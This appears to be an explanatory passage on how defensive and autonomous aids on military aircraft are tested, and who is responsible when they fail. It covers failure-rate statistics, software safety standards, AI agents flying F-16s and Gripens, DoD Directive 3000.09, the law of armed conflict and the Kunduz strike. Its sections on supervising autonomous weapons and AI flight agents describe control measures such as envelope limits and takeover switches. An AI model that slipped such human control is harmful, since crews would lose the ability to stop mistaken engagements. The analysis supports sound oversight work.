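A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If engineers fix the fault instead, the count should normally start again, because the earlier trials tested a different aid.

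### Shared conditions and an enemy who adapts

Testers rarely get 300 independent trials. They might fly 30 times and simulate ten launches on each flight, so that every group of ten has the same weather, terrain and individual sensor. If those shared conditions completely determined the result, the testers would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 10%.

Results from trials in the same group are usually partly correlated. A standard approximation from survey statistics accounts for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 trials count as about 158, and the bound nearly doubles to 1.9%.

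An overall rate can also be misleading for a condition that testers barely tried. If only 10 of the 300 launches took place in haze and the aid didn't fail in any of them, the tests support only the claim that its failure rate in haze is below 26%. A crew flying in haze should use that figure.

The formula also holds only if future launches resemble the tested ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them different. In an invented example, an aid fails every time against one unusual kind of launch but against no other, and each trial has a 1 in 500 chance of being that kind. The aid would have a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials. If an enemy later used that kind for half its launches, the same aid's failure rate would rise from 0.2% to 50%.

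More trials of the same mixture are an inefficient way to find such a weakness. Testers need a separate team that deliberately looks for failures, and the Department of Defense directive requires weapon systems to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". But testers can't calculate a failure rate from a month of unsuccessful searching, because the result depends on the searchers' skill. An air force should therefore treat the rate measured in trials as valid only for the threats known on the test date.

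### How safety standards set the rigour of software work

Engineers can't confirm very low failure rates through trials, so they also examine how developers specified and built the software. The directive calls for system safety work under the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. The standard rates software from 1, which requires the most rigorous safety work, to 5, which requires none, based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over it.

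| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
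| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can skip the design analysis as well. At index 4 they only have to run safety tests.

Software that launches interceptors automatically would have index 1, since a mistake could kill another crew before anyone could stop it. If a crew member has to approve each launch, the developers might argue for the redundant category and index 2, which would be reasonable only if the approval step prevents wrong launches. A rushed pilot who accepts 90% of wrong proposals, as in the earlier simulator example, adds almost no protection, yet index 2 would let the project skip the code analysis. A project should have to measure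 the effect of crew approval in a simulator of that kind before counting it as a safeguard.

### Why learned components fit badly

Many aircraft projects also follow DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software in civil aviation. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, then show that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

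This works well for an interlock. The rule "Release nothing while there is weight on the wheels" becomes a few lines of code that an engineer can read and then test with and without weight on the wheels.

Checking an aid's code works badly for a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and one input can exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can match any one of them to a requirement. A reviewer can establish that the code multiplies correctly without knowing whether the network will label an ambulance as a military truck.

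Often nobody can write the requirement in full, which is one reason for using a neural network. The training examples then largely define what the network should do, so reviewers have to examine them as closely as they would a specification. They need to know whether the examples cover the conditions of use, whether the labels are right, and whether the developers kept the test examples separate from the training data. They also need to check whether small changes in the input change the output, and how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

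Two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, have been working on this for civil aviation through a joint committee, G-34/WG-114. In 2021 the committee published a survey of the gaps in existing standards. It then started work on ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and approving machine-learning products, which was still a draft in early 2025. The committee planned to limit the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. That limit would suit a radar classifier but would exclude cognitive electronic warfare equipment that updates itself in flight and agents that learn by trial and error.

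Engineers can surround a learned component with conventional software that limits what it can do. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes simulator tests to confirm that an AI flying an F-16 cannot exceed the aircraft's limits, whatever it commands. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports tests of rules that keep an aircraft within limits its users set. These limits prevent errors that people can define in advance, such as flying too low or leaving the permitted area, but an AI that stays within them can still intercept the wrong aircraft.

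### What evidence the data should carry in flight

An aid that passed its trials with good data may fail with bad data, so it needs to check in flight that its data are as good as they were in the trials. Every important data item should carry its source, age, estimated error and any agreement with independent sources. Designers should decide beforehand what the aid does when one of these is missing or outside its limits. The table shows how this might work for a reported missile launcher.

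| Evidence | Example | Fallback if it is missing or inadequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Another aircraft's radar warning receiver | Show the launcher as unconfirmed, and don't count the report as separate evidence |
| Age | 15 minutes | Enlarge the area to avoid |
| Estimated error | 500 metres at the time of the report | Warn of a general area, and never use the position for aiming |
| Independent agreement | The crew's own receiver detects a matching radar | Propose a detour, but leave jamming to the crew |

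The age of a position report can matter far more than its original error. A report may be off by 500 metres at first, but a launcher that drives away at 40 km/h may be 10 km from the reported position after 15 minutes.

The right fallback differs between aids. A dispenser that can't tell what kind of missile is coming should probably still release a general-purpose set of flares, whereas a weapon-aiming aid without a reliable position should block weapon release. The directive sets a fallback for weapon systems, which must end an engagement or ask for more operator input if they can't complete it within the time and area their operators intended. Before autonomous weapons that need senior approval are fielded, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring the data inputs for changes that could contribute to failures.

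Testers should try each fallback by removing one input at a time, and then several together, because jamming may disrupt more than one at once. Saab (2025), the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen fighter, ran a test of this kind on Centaur, an AI agent from the company Helsing. During flight trials, the team switched off the command-and-control data that Centaur normally received. Saab's announcement doesn't report how much worse the agent then performed.

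### AI agents in fighters, 2025 and 2026

Centaur is one of the agents that have recently flown real fighters and chosen their own manoeuvres. Of the public tests, these flights come closest to testing an aid that acts for the crew throughout a fight.

| Flights | What the agent controlled | Who was aboard | What they could stop | What the flights left untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A, autumn 2025 | Manoeuvres to evade a simulated missile | Two crew | The agent, by taking over the controls | Detecting a real missile |
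| X-62A, April 2026 | Locking on to a live jet and intercepting it | Apparently two people | Not published | Radar data; weapon release |
| F-16 at Eglin, July 2026 | Most of the flight after take-off | One test pilot | The agent, with one switch | Combat between groups of aircraft |
| Gripen E, announced November 2026 | The aircraft in long-range combat trials | Not published | Not published | No failure rate published |

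The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". They took over again when the agent escaped, the simulated missile hit or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

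The flights reported in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) tested whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations would fly the real aircraft in the same way, and the participants concluded that they did. The article quotes a Lockheed executive telling reporters that "the pilot didn't have to do anything", which is a fair description of the manoeuvre. But the warning was simulated too, so the flights provide no evidence about false alarms or missed launches, where much of the risk in a defensive aid lies. The flights were also not meant to measure how often the agents escaped, since some of the scenarios were impossible to survive.

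The agents' behaviour could still surprise the crew. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away from the turn, so that the people on board floated out of their seats. A fighter pilot on the project said the agents sometimes did things he didn't recognise as traditional ways to evade a missile. A pilot can't easily tell an unfamiliar but good manoeuvre from a fault, and has very little time to decide whether to take over.

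Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in the project. At least five agents flew, so each may have had about 20 test points. Even a perfect record over 20 independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The April 2026 tests, HAVE HEAT, used real sensor data. An infrared pod tracked a crewed T-38 training jet, and the agent steered the X-62A to intercept it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the agent also locked on to the target, a task people had done in the 2024 dogfight tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) adds that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. HAVE HEAT therefore came closer to testing the whole chain from sensor to action.

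Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not how many attempts failed. If none failed and all 27 were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11%. If each flight's conditions determined its results, the flights amount to only eight trials, and the bound would be 31%. Each intercept also had an intended target from the start, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent can choose the right aircraft among several.

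At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, engineers have modified ordinary F-16s to carry AI agents under the VENOM programme. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes flights in June to check the modified aircraft and the first flights under an agent's control in July. The test pilot was alone. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the pilot took off and the AI flew most of the rest.

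DARPA (2026), the Pentagon research agency that runs VENOM with the Air Force, says the pilot can change between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". To stop the agent this way, the pilot has to notice the problem and be physically able to act during a violent manoeuvre. The test plan King describes addresses this with simulator work on keeping aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot's body can stand. The July flights mainly show that the equipment and the handover work. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then DARPA's programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

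The Gripen E has gone furthest towards service. In the 2025 flights, Centaur manoeuvred against a real Gripen D and cued the pilot to fire, so a person still made the final decision about the weapon. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot was ready to take control. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programmes, gives the result against a human pilot in May as "50/50". That is impressive for an agent less than six months into the project, but the score doesn't measure how often the agent does something harmful.

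Saab has since flown its own agents. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* says they controlled the aircraft in combat beyond visual range, and AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) says the trials have lasted about two years. Nilsson told journalists in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that they were now waiting on the Swedish customer. He may be right, but people outside the programme cannot check without a published error rate and a list of the conditions tested.

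### When a change voids earlier tests

Test results apply only to the version of the aid that was tested. After a threat-library update, engineers can reduce retesting by replaying recorded signals through the old and new versions. If 40 of 10,000 recordings now produce a different response, engineers can examine those 40 first. The new entries also need their own trials.

This method is of little use with a new sensor, because the recordings contain what the old sensor detected. An infrared sensor with greater range, for example, may detect both missiles and factory chimneys from farther away. The old false-alarm rate then no longer applies, even if the software is unchanged. Retraining a neural network also puts its old test results in doubt, because the network may lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

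The directive requires more tests for each new or revised operating state. A change that affects how a system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. A software load that changed what SEMI does on the CH-47's flare dispenser would be such a change.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new data. Rapid correction is valuable, but it makes test results go out of date sooner. During Have Remy, Lockheed's engineers developed and tested updates in hours and then sent them to the aircraft. Nilsson's slides describe a new version of Centaur every week, each with about 30 years of simulated experience. At the number of intercepts per flight in HAVE HEAT, 300 intercepts would take about 89 flights, too many to repeat for each weekly version.

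Simulation has to supply the test runs that real flights can't. King reports that VENOM's engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions vary. According to AIN, Saab's new computing centre can repeat a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time that once allowed 1,200. A billion runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 3 in a billion, but only inside the simulator. If the simulator models the effect of rain on an infrared sensor wrongly, every run in rain contains the same mistake.

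Testers can measure that weakness by using the simulation to predict the outcome of each real flight and counting the mismatches. Every failure in flight is either one the simulator predicted or a mismatch, so the real failure rate can't exceed the predicted failure rate plus the mismatch rate. After 30 independent flights with no mismatch, the bound on the mismatch rate is still about 10%, no matter how many simulations were run. Flights can also provide more than a pass or fail result. Have Remy included monitoring software that compares an agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. A growing difference in turn rate or timing could warn engineers of a problem before it causes a failure.

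## Who is responsible for a decision an aid proposed or carried out

A defensive aid that has completed 300 trials without a failure may still fail once in a hundred uses. An air force that fits the aid to its aircraft accepts that some crews will experience such a failure. Military policy and the law of armed conflict hold people, not equipment, responsible for the result. They are less clear about how to divide that responsibility among the pilot who selected a mode, the engineer who wrote the data file and the officials who approved the aid.

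### What the US directive asks of people

Directive 3000.09, the 2023 Department of Defense policy that sets testing rules for autonomous weapons, also requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both crewed armed aircraft and drones, and both bombs and "non-kinetic" force, which would include jamming.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. The standard does not require constant control, so a pilot who selects an automatic mode can meet it, provided they know enough about the mode and the situation to judge whether to use it.

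The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. In a gunship attack, a ground commander might authorise the strike, the aircraft's captain might direct it and the weapon operator might carry it out. All three have this duty, but the directive doesn't specify how to divide the blame if the attack goes wrong.

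Other duties come earlier. The armed services must certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities and limits. Senior regional commanders must use it in ways that fit its design, testing and certification. If testers tried an interceptor only over the sea, a commander who orders its use over a city takes a risk the tests didn't measure.

The directive also requires controls and displays to distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A switch like the CH-47's SEMI setting, whose effect depended on the software loaded, would meet the first requirement poorly. But a display could meet all three and still give no sign that a target's coordinates were 400 metres off, because a system's status does not show whether its target data are correct.

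The definition of "failure" includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, spoofing and unanticipated situations, as well as technical faults. A developer therefore can't dismiss a false satellite-navigation position as an outside event that the design didn't need to handle.

### Four aids under the directive

The Pentagon has not published a classification of the four aids below. The table applies the directive's wording to them.

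| Aid | Does the directive apply? | Category | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flares on an unarmed transport | No | None | Not needed |
| Automatic jammer on a fighter | Yes, if a jammer counts as a weapon system | Autonomous | Not needed: non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Onboard interceptor that fires by itself | Yes | Operator-supervised autonomous, if the crew can stop it in time | Not needed, if it meets every condition for onboard defence |
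| Guided bomb released at a computed moment on a target the pilot chose | Yes | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |

The directive does not cover the transport's flares, because it excludes unarmed platforms. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, and a flare dispenser probably isn't a weapon. The gunship is armed, so only the second exclusion could apply to its dispenser. The same may soon be true of tankers, since a tanker that carries interceptors is hard to describe as unarmed.

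Both exclusions make sense in a policy meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target. But because of them, the directive does not cover cases such as automatic flares setting fire to a refuelling point, so ordinary safety rules and military discipline have to cover them instead.

The jammer is a harder case because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate dictionary of military terms. If a jammer is a weapon system and can select a radar and jam it without the pilot's approval, it counts as autonomous. Leaving it in a semi-automatic mode doesn't change this, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode meant for autonomous operation.

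An autonomous jammer is exempt from senior review if it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, not people). The exemption depends on the intended target, not on who else uses the same frequencies, so a jammer that could blind a friendly radar can still qualify.

The exemption applies to the interceptor only when the weapon engages materiel targets in local defence, against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. The defended platform must also have people on board. Since the exemption includes networked defence, it could cover a tanker that fires to protect another crewed aircraft.

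An operator must also supervise the weapon, which is the condition most open to doubt. The directive defines supervision as the ability to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether a crew has time for that depends on how far away the sensors detect the missile. An interceptor's first mistake could kill another crew, so it seems right to require that the crew have time to stop the first launch. Under that reading, the weapon would need senior review. The Pentagon could argue that it is enough for the crew to be able to prevent the next launch, which is reasonable for a weapon whose first mistake does little harm.

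The guided bomb is the simplest case. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that software may perform in a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as an operator selects the target. The selection has to be specific, so a pilot may select a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a certain model.

Even a specific choice of target can go out of date. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander is responsible if this results in an unlawful attack.

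The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so it would not cover an ordinary bomb and probably would not cover the shells from a gunship's guns. A crew that fires those shells at the wrong building is accountable under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

### Exemption changes who signs

In the Pentagon's senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

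Few weapons seem to go through this process. According to Lawfare, a legal and security website, the Congressional Research Service knew of none that had done so by 2019. The directive does not ban any kind of weapon, although news reports often suggest it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

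An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and controls they can understand. Officials are supposed to record why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, personnel also remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities".

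For an exempt interceptor, more junior officials in the normal purchasing process make the decision that three senior officials would otherwise make. The exemption explains who approved the interceptor, but it does not excuse that person or the crew if the interceptor later hits a friendly aircraft.

The exemption also depends on how people use the weapon. Commanders need the senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. At least on a plain reading, a tanker crew that fired its interceptors at an aircraft that had not fired would not be intercepting an attempted attack. Planners should settle such cases before the flight.

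### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version by early December, though it may have issued one internally, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

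The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An automatic flare dispenser could meet that definition, since a crew can switch it off after a false alarm. An interceptor could also meet it even if the crew could take corrective action only after it had hit someone, too late to prevent the harm.

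The memorandum's "Accountability" section makes commanders at every level answerable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not specify who is responsible for a mistaken weapon release.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review process into law. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". For this, the draft would require supervision, a way to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses.

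Those records would do more to help assign responsibility than the phrase about ultimate human responsibility, because without them an inquiry can't establish what an operator could have known. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom and less detailed instructions. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

The defence secretary must report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The secretary must also describe and explain changes to the directive, so a congressional committee could learn about an update before the public does.

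The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a responsible-AI plan that the Pentagon published in 2022 but has not finished carrying out. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), government auditors found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The office that supports the work had filled three of its ten posts. The auditors also found that the Pentagon counted finished tasks but did not measure whether they made its AI more trustworthy. A programme manager who relies on the plan as evidence of careful oversight is therefore relying on a plan with just over half its tasks complete.

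### What the law of armed conflict requires

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United Kingdom and most NATO members are parties. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and conducts its own legal reviews of weapons.

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that it has special protection, as a hospital does, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

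When the UK ratified the treaty in 1998, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. It also stated that the duty to cancel an attack falls only on those with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. For a crew supervising an aid, the equipment helps to determine which precautions are feasible and whether the crew can cancel. If a display can measure the distance from friendly troops to a proposed target in a few seconds, that check is clearly feasible. If an aid leaves the crew no time to stop a launch, the crew has no duty to stop it, and whoever decided to permit automatic launches has to take the precautions.

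A gunship's crew, unusually, can stop an attack between shells. The crew of a fast jet can't cancel an attack after dropping an unguided bomb. If a guided weapon accepts new instructions in flight, any duty to cancel the attack lasts as long as someone can still divert the weapon.

The treaty defines an "attack" as violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, which includes firing an interceptor at an enemy missile but not releasing flares. Jamming normally isn't an attack either, though lawyers disagree about jamming that foreseeably causes physical harm. The treaty also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so a crew must consider a crowded town when it sets its flares or jammer to automatic.

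Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The US directive also calls for a legal review when a service develops, buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Such a review covers the weapon's expected uses and doesn't approve any particular attack.

Frequent software updates make legal reviews of weapons harder. An update to the threat library can change what an automatic interceptor fires at, so it seems to count as modifying the weapon. But the US Air Force wants to deliver library updates within hours, and lawyers can't examine each one properly in that time. A workable compromise would be for lawyers to review the limits within which programmers may change the library, and to require a new review only for changes outside those limits.

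### British policy, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy covers more equipment than the US directive does. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI. It would cover a neural network that classifies missile warnings for a flare dispenser, even on an unarmed transport aircraft, but not a conventional dispenser that follows fixed logic, although the crew may understand the conventional one no better.

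The UK's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapon systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. The policy is firmer about responsibility. It requires officials to clearly establish both responsibility and the means of human control for the whole life of a system.

In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to adopt new international law that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the kinds of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

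An onboard interceptor would meet several of these conditions. It fires at missiles, which are military objects by nature, and each engagement lasts seconds. But debris could fall on people below, and an unpredictable classifier might target an airliner. The ICRC's limits would therefore give an air force reason to permit automatic launches only in certain airspace. The US exemption for onboard defence contains no such limit.

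Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts particular weapons. The convention's group of governmental experts works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. The UN set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security reported modest progress on draft text but no treaty, and said the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon was still among the main disagreements. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November.

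Even a treaty probably wouldn't cover most aircraft aids. Flares aren't weapons, and a bomb aimed at a target the pilot chose isn't autonomous under any of the main definitions. Responsibility for these aids will still depend on existing law and each air force's discipline.

### Who controls what, and who could have known

Responsibility for a mistake should depend on what each person controlled and what each could have known in time. The table applies these two criteria to decisions based on position data and electronic warfare. The last column lists conduct that could justify a sanction, from a reprimand to a court martial.

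| Person | Controls | Could have known | Sanctionable conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commander | The mission, the rules for using force, where crews may use automatic modes | Reports of interference, limits found in testing, gaps in the briefing | Ordering use outside the limits; ignoring a credible warning |
| Aircraft captain | Modes, route, whether to continue | Briefings, displays, doubts that the crew voiced | Selecting a forbidden mode; continuing despite an unresolved conflict |
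| Crew member | A sensor, a designated point or a consent switch | What he or she saw and heard | Skipping a required check; not passing on a contradiction |
| Mission-data programmer | Library entries and stored responses | Overlapping entries, workarounds, test results | Releasing an entry without the required checks |
| Maintainer | The condition of the equipment and the software loaded | Fault records and test readings | Loading the wrong file; signing for work not done |
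| Manufacturer | The design, the manuals, the warnings to customers | Faults found in development or reported by other users | Breach of contract; concealing a defect |

Suppose the gunship flies through satellite interference and its receiver appears to recover, but the position it gives is still wrong by 300 metres. The crew fires at stored coordinates and hits a house. If the briefing warned of interference and the procedures required an independent fix, the captain should answer for skipping it. If headquarters knew of the interference and told nobody, the commander bears more responsibility. If the display showed a small uncertainty around the false position, the crew had little reason to doubt it, and an inquiry should ask why the designers let the aid resume its normal role without an independent check.

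In an electronic warfare example, a fighter's jammer disrupts a friendly radar because a hostile entry in the threat library is too broad. The pilot permitted jamming hours earlier and had no way to inspect the entry. The programmer controlled the entry, but may have written it as a workaround because a proper fix would have taken a year. If so, the official who accepted the workaround shares responsibility. If the radar's owners had changed its signal without telling anyone, the programmer couldn't have known the entry would match it either.

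Such cases show why the programmer's row is easy to overlook. A programmer's error may remain in a file for months and affect every aircraft that loads it, while a crew member's error happens at a recorded time and can be heard on the intercom. Air forces that can name the pilot of every flight should also be able to name who approved each library entry and show what evidence that person had.

Manufacturers are the hardest to hold to account in court, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the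 US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis air defence system, and an appeals court rejected their claims.

These rules give a manufacturer a reason to tell the government about faults, but they also move responsibility to the officials who approved the specifications. NSPM-11 moves more responsibility to the government by requiring contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault and the government delays the fix, the government is responsible for the delay.

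A manufacturer can also refuse a use it considers unsafe. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Liang reports that the Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive measures against the company. Whichever side was right, a customer that insists on a use against the maker's explicit advice can't later claim it wasn't warned.

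### Discipline after Kunduz

The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz offers a rare chance to compare such a map with how a military responded. US Central Command announced in April 2016 that 16 service members, including a general, had faced administrative or disciplinary action. The measures included counselling, retraining, letters of reprimand, suspension and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges.

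Central Command accepted that some of the personnel involved broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not consider this a war crime because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments out of proportion to the destruction and wanted an independent investigation instead of one by the military responsible.

The map identifies several people with both control and knowledge: the navigator who passed on an outdated reading, the captain who did not respond to the camera operator's doubt, the ground commander who requested an attack on a compound he couldn't see, and the headquarters staff who let the firing continue.

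The announced sanctions fit the map in one important respect, because they extended above the aircrew to a general. The military withheld most names and didn't publicly link each sanction to a particular act, so outsiders can't check the fit person by person or tell whether a junior operator received a harsher penalty than a senior officer who had more time to stop the attack.

Central Command counted the equipment failures that night among the mitigating factors. That was fair to the crew, who hadn't caused the data link to fail. But no announcement identified anyone who was held responsible for the failed link, the controller's missing batteries or the decision to let gunships fly without a stored list of protected sites. Aircraft later carried the list from take-off, which suggests that someone could have arranged this before the attack.

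Some of these failures may have been no individual's fault, since a data link can break despite good maintenance. The organisation can still owe a remedy, because international law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do. The US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, as condolences and without accepting legal liability.

### The argument over a responsibility gap

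Some philosophers think automation can leave nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias made the general case in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from experience and changes its behaviour, its makers and users may lose that ability, and it becomes unfair to blame them.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers couldn't foresee this choice and may have warned that it could choose wrongly. The commander who sent it didn't order the attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for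 each death.

The argument applies to few of the aids on today's aircraft. Anyone who reads the rule stored in a dispenser can predict what it will do, and the same is true of a computer that times a bomb's release. The argument is more plausible for a learned classifier that triggers an interceptor, because no engineer can list the objects it will mistake for missiles.

The usual view is that responsibility lies with the people who chose the mode and the people who put the system into service. They are responsible for accepting the risk even if they couldn't foresee the particular error. An employer who sends out a lorry with weak brakes is responsible when it fails to stop at a junction, even without knowing in advance which junction it would be.

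A calculation with invented figures shows how much more an organisation can know than a crew. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year with one false missile warning every 50 hours, and spends 1% of its time close to fuel or people on the ground. If the crews leave their flares on automatic throughout, the fleet should expect

10,000 ÷ 50 × 0.01 = 2

unnecessary releases in dangerous places each year. A pilot who flies 200 of those hours should expect 0.04, or one in 25 years. Each release will surprise the pilot, but the official who approved the mode could have predicted the yearly total from the test results.

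This reply is weaker if the testing was too limited to give a failure rate, or if an enemy has found a weakness that no tester tried. Even then, the officials know they lack the evidence, and someone still signs the decision to field an interceptor whose worst failure rate is unknown.

Under criminal law, war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so an honest mistake usually isn't one, however terrible the result. People at Kunduz chose the target, gave permission and fired, and no one went on trial. Much of the supposed gap in criminal responsibility therefore exists without any autonomy. Automation could widen the gap by making more deaths the result of honest mistakes, since people could truthfully say they relied on an approved aid. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the US directive on this point, among others, as an inadequate response to the accountability problems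 of autonomous weapons. The criticism is fair in that the directive assigns many duties but sets no particular penalty for neglecting them.

Administrative sanctions and payments by the state can cover cases that criminal law doesn't, but they work only if an inquiry looks beyond the last person who operated the controls.

### Blaming the crew for what it couldn't see

The opposite worry is that automation will lead people to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

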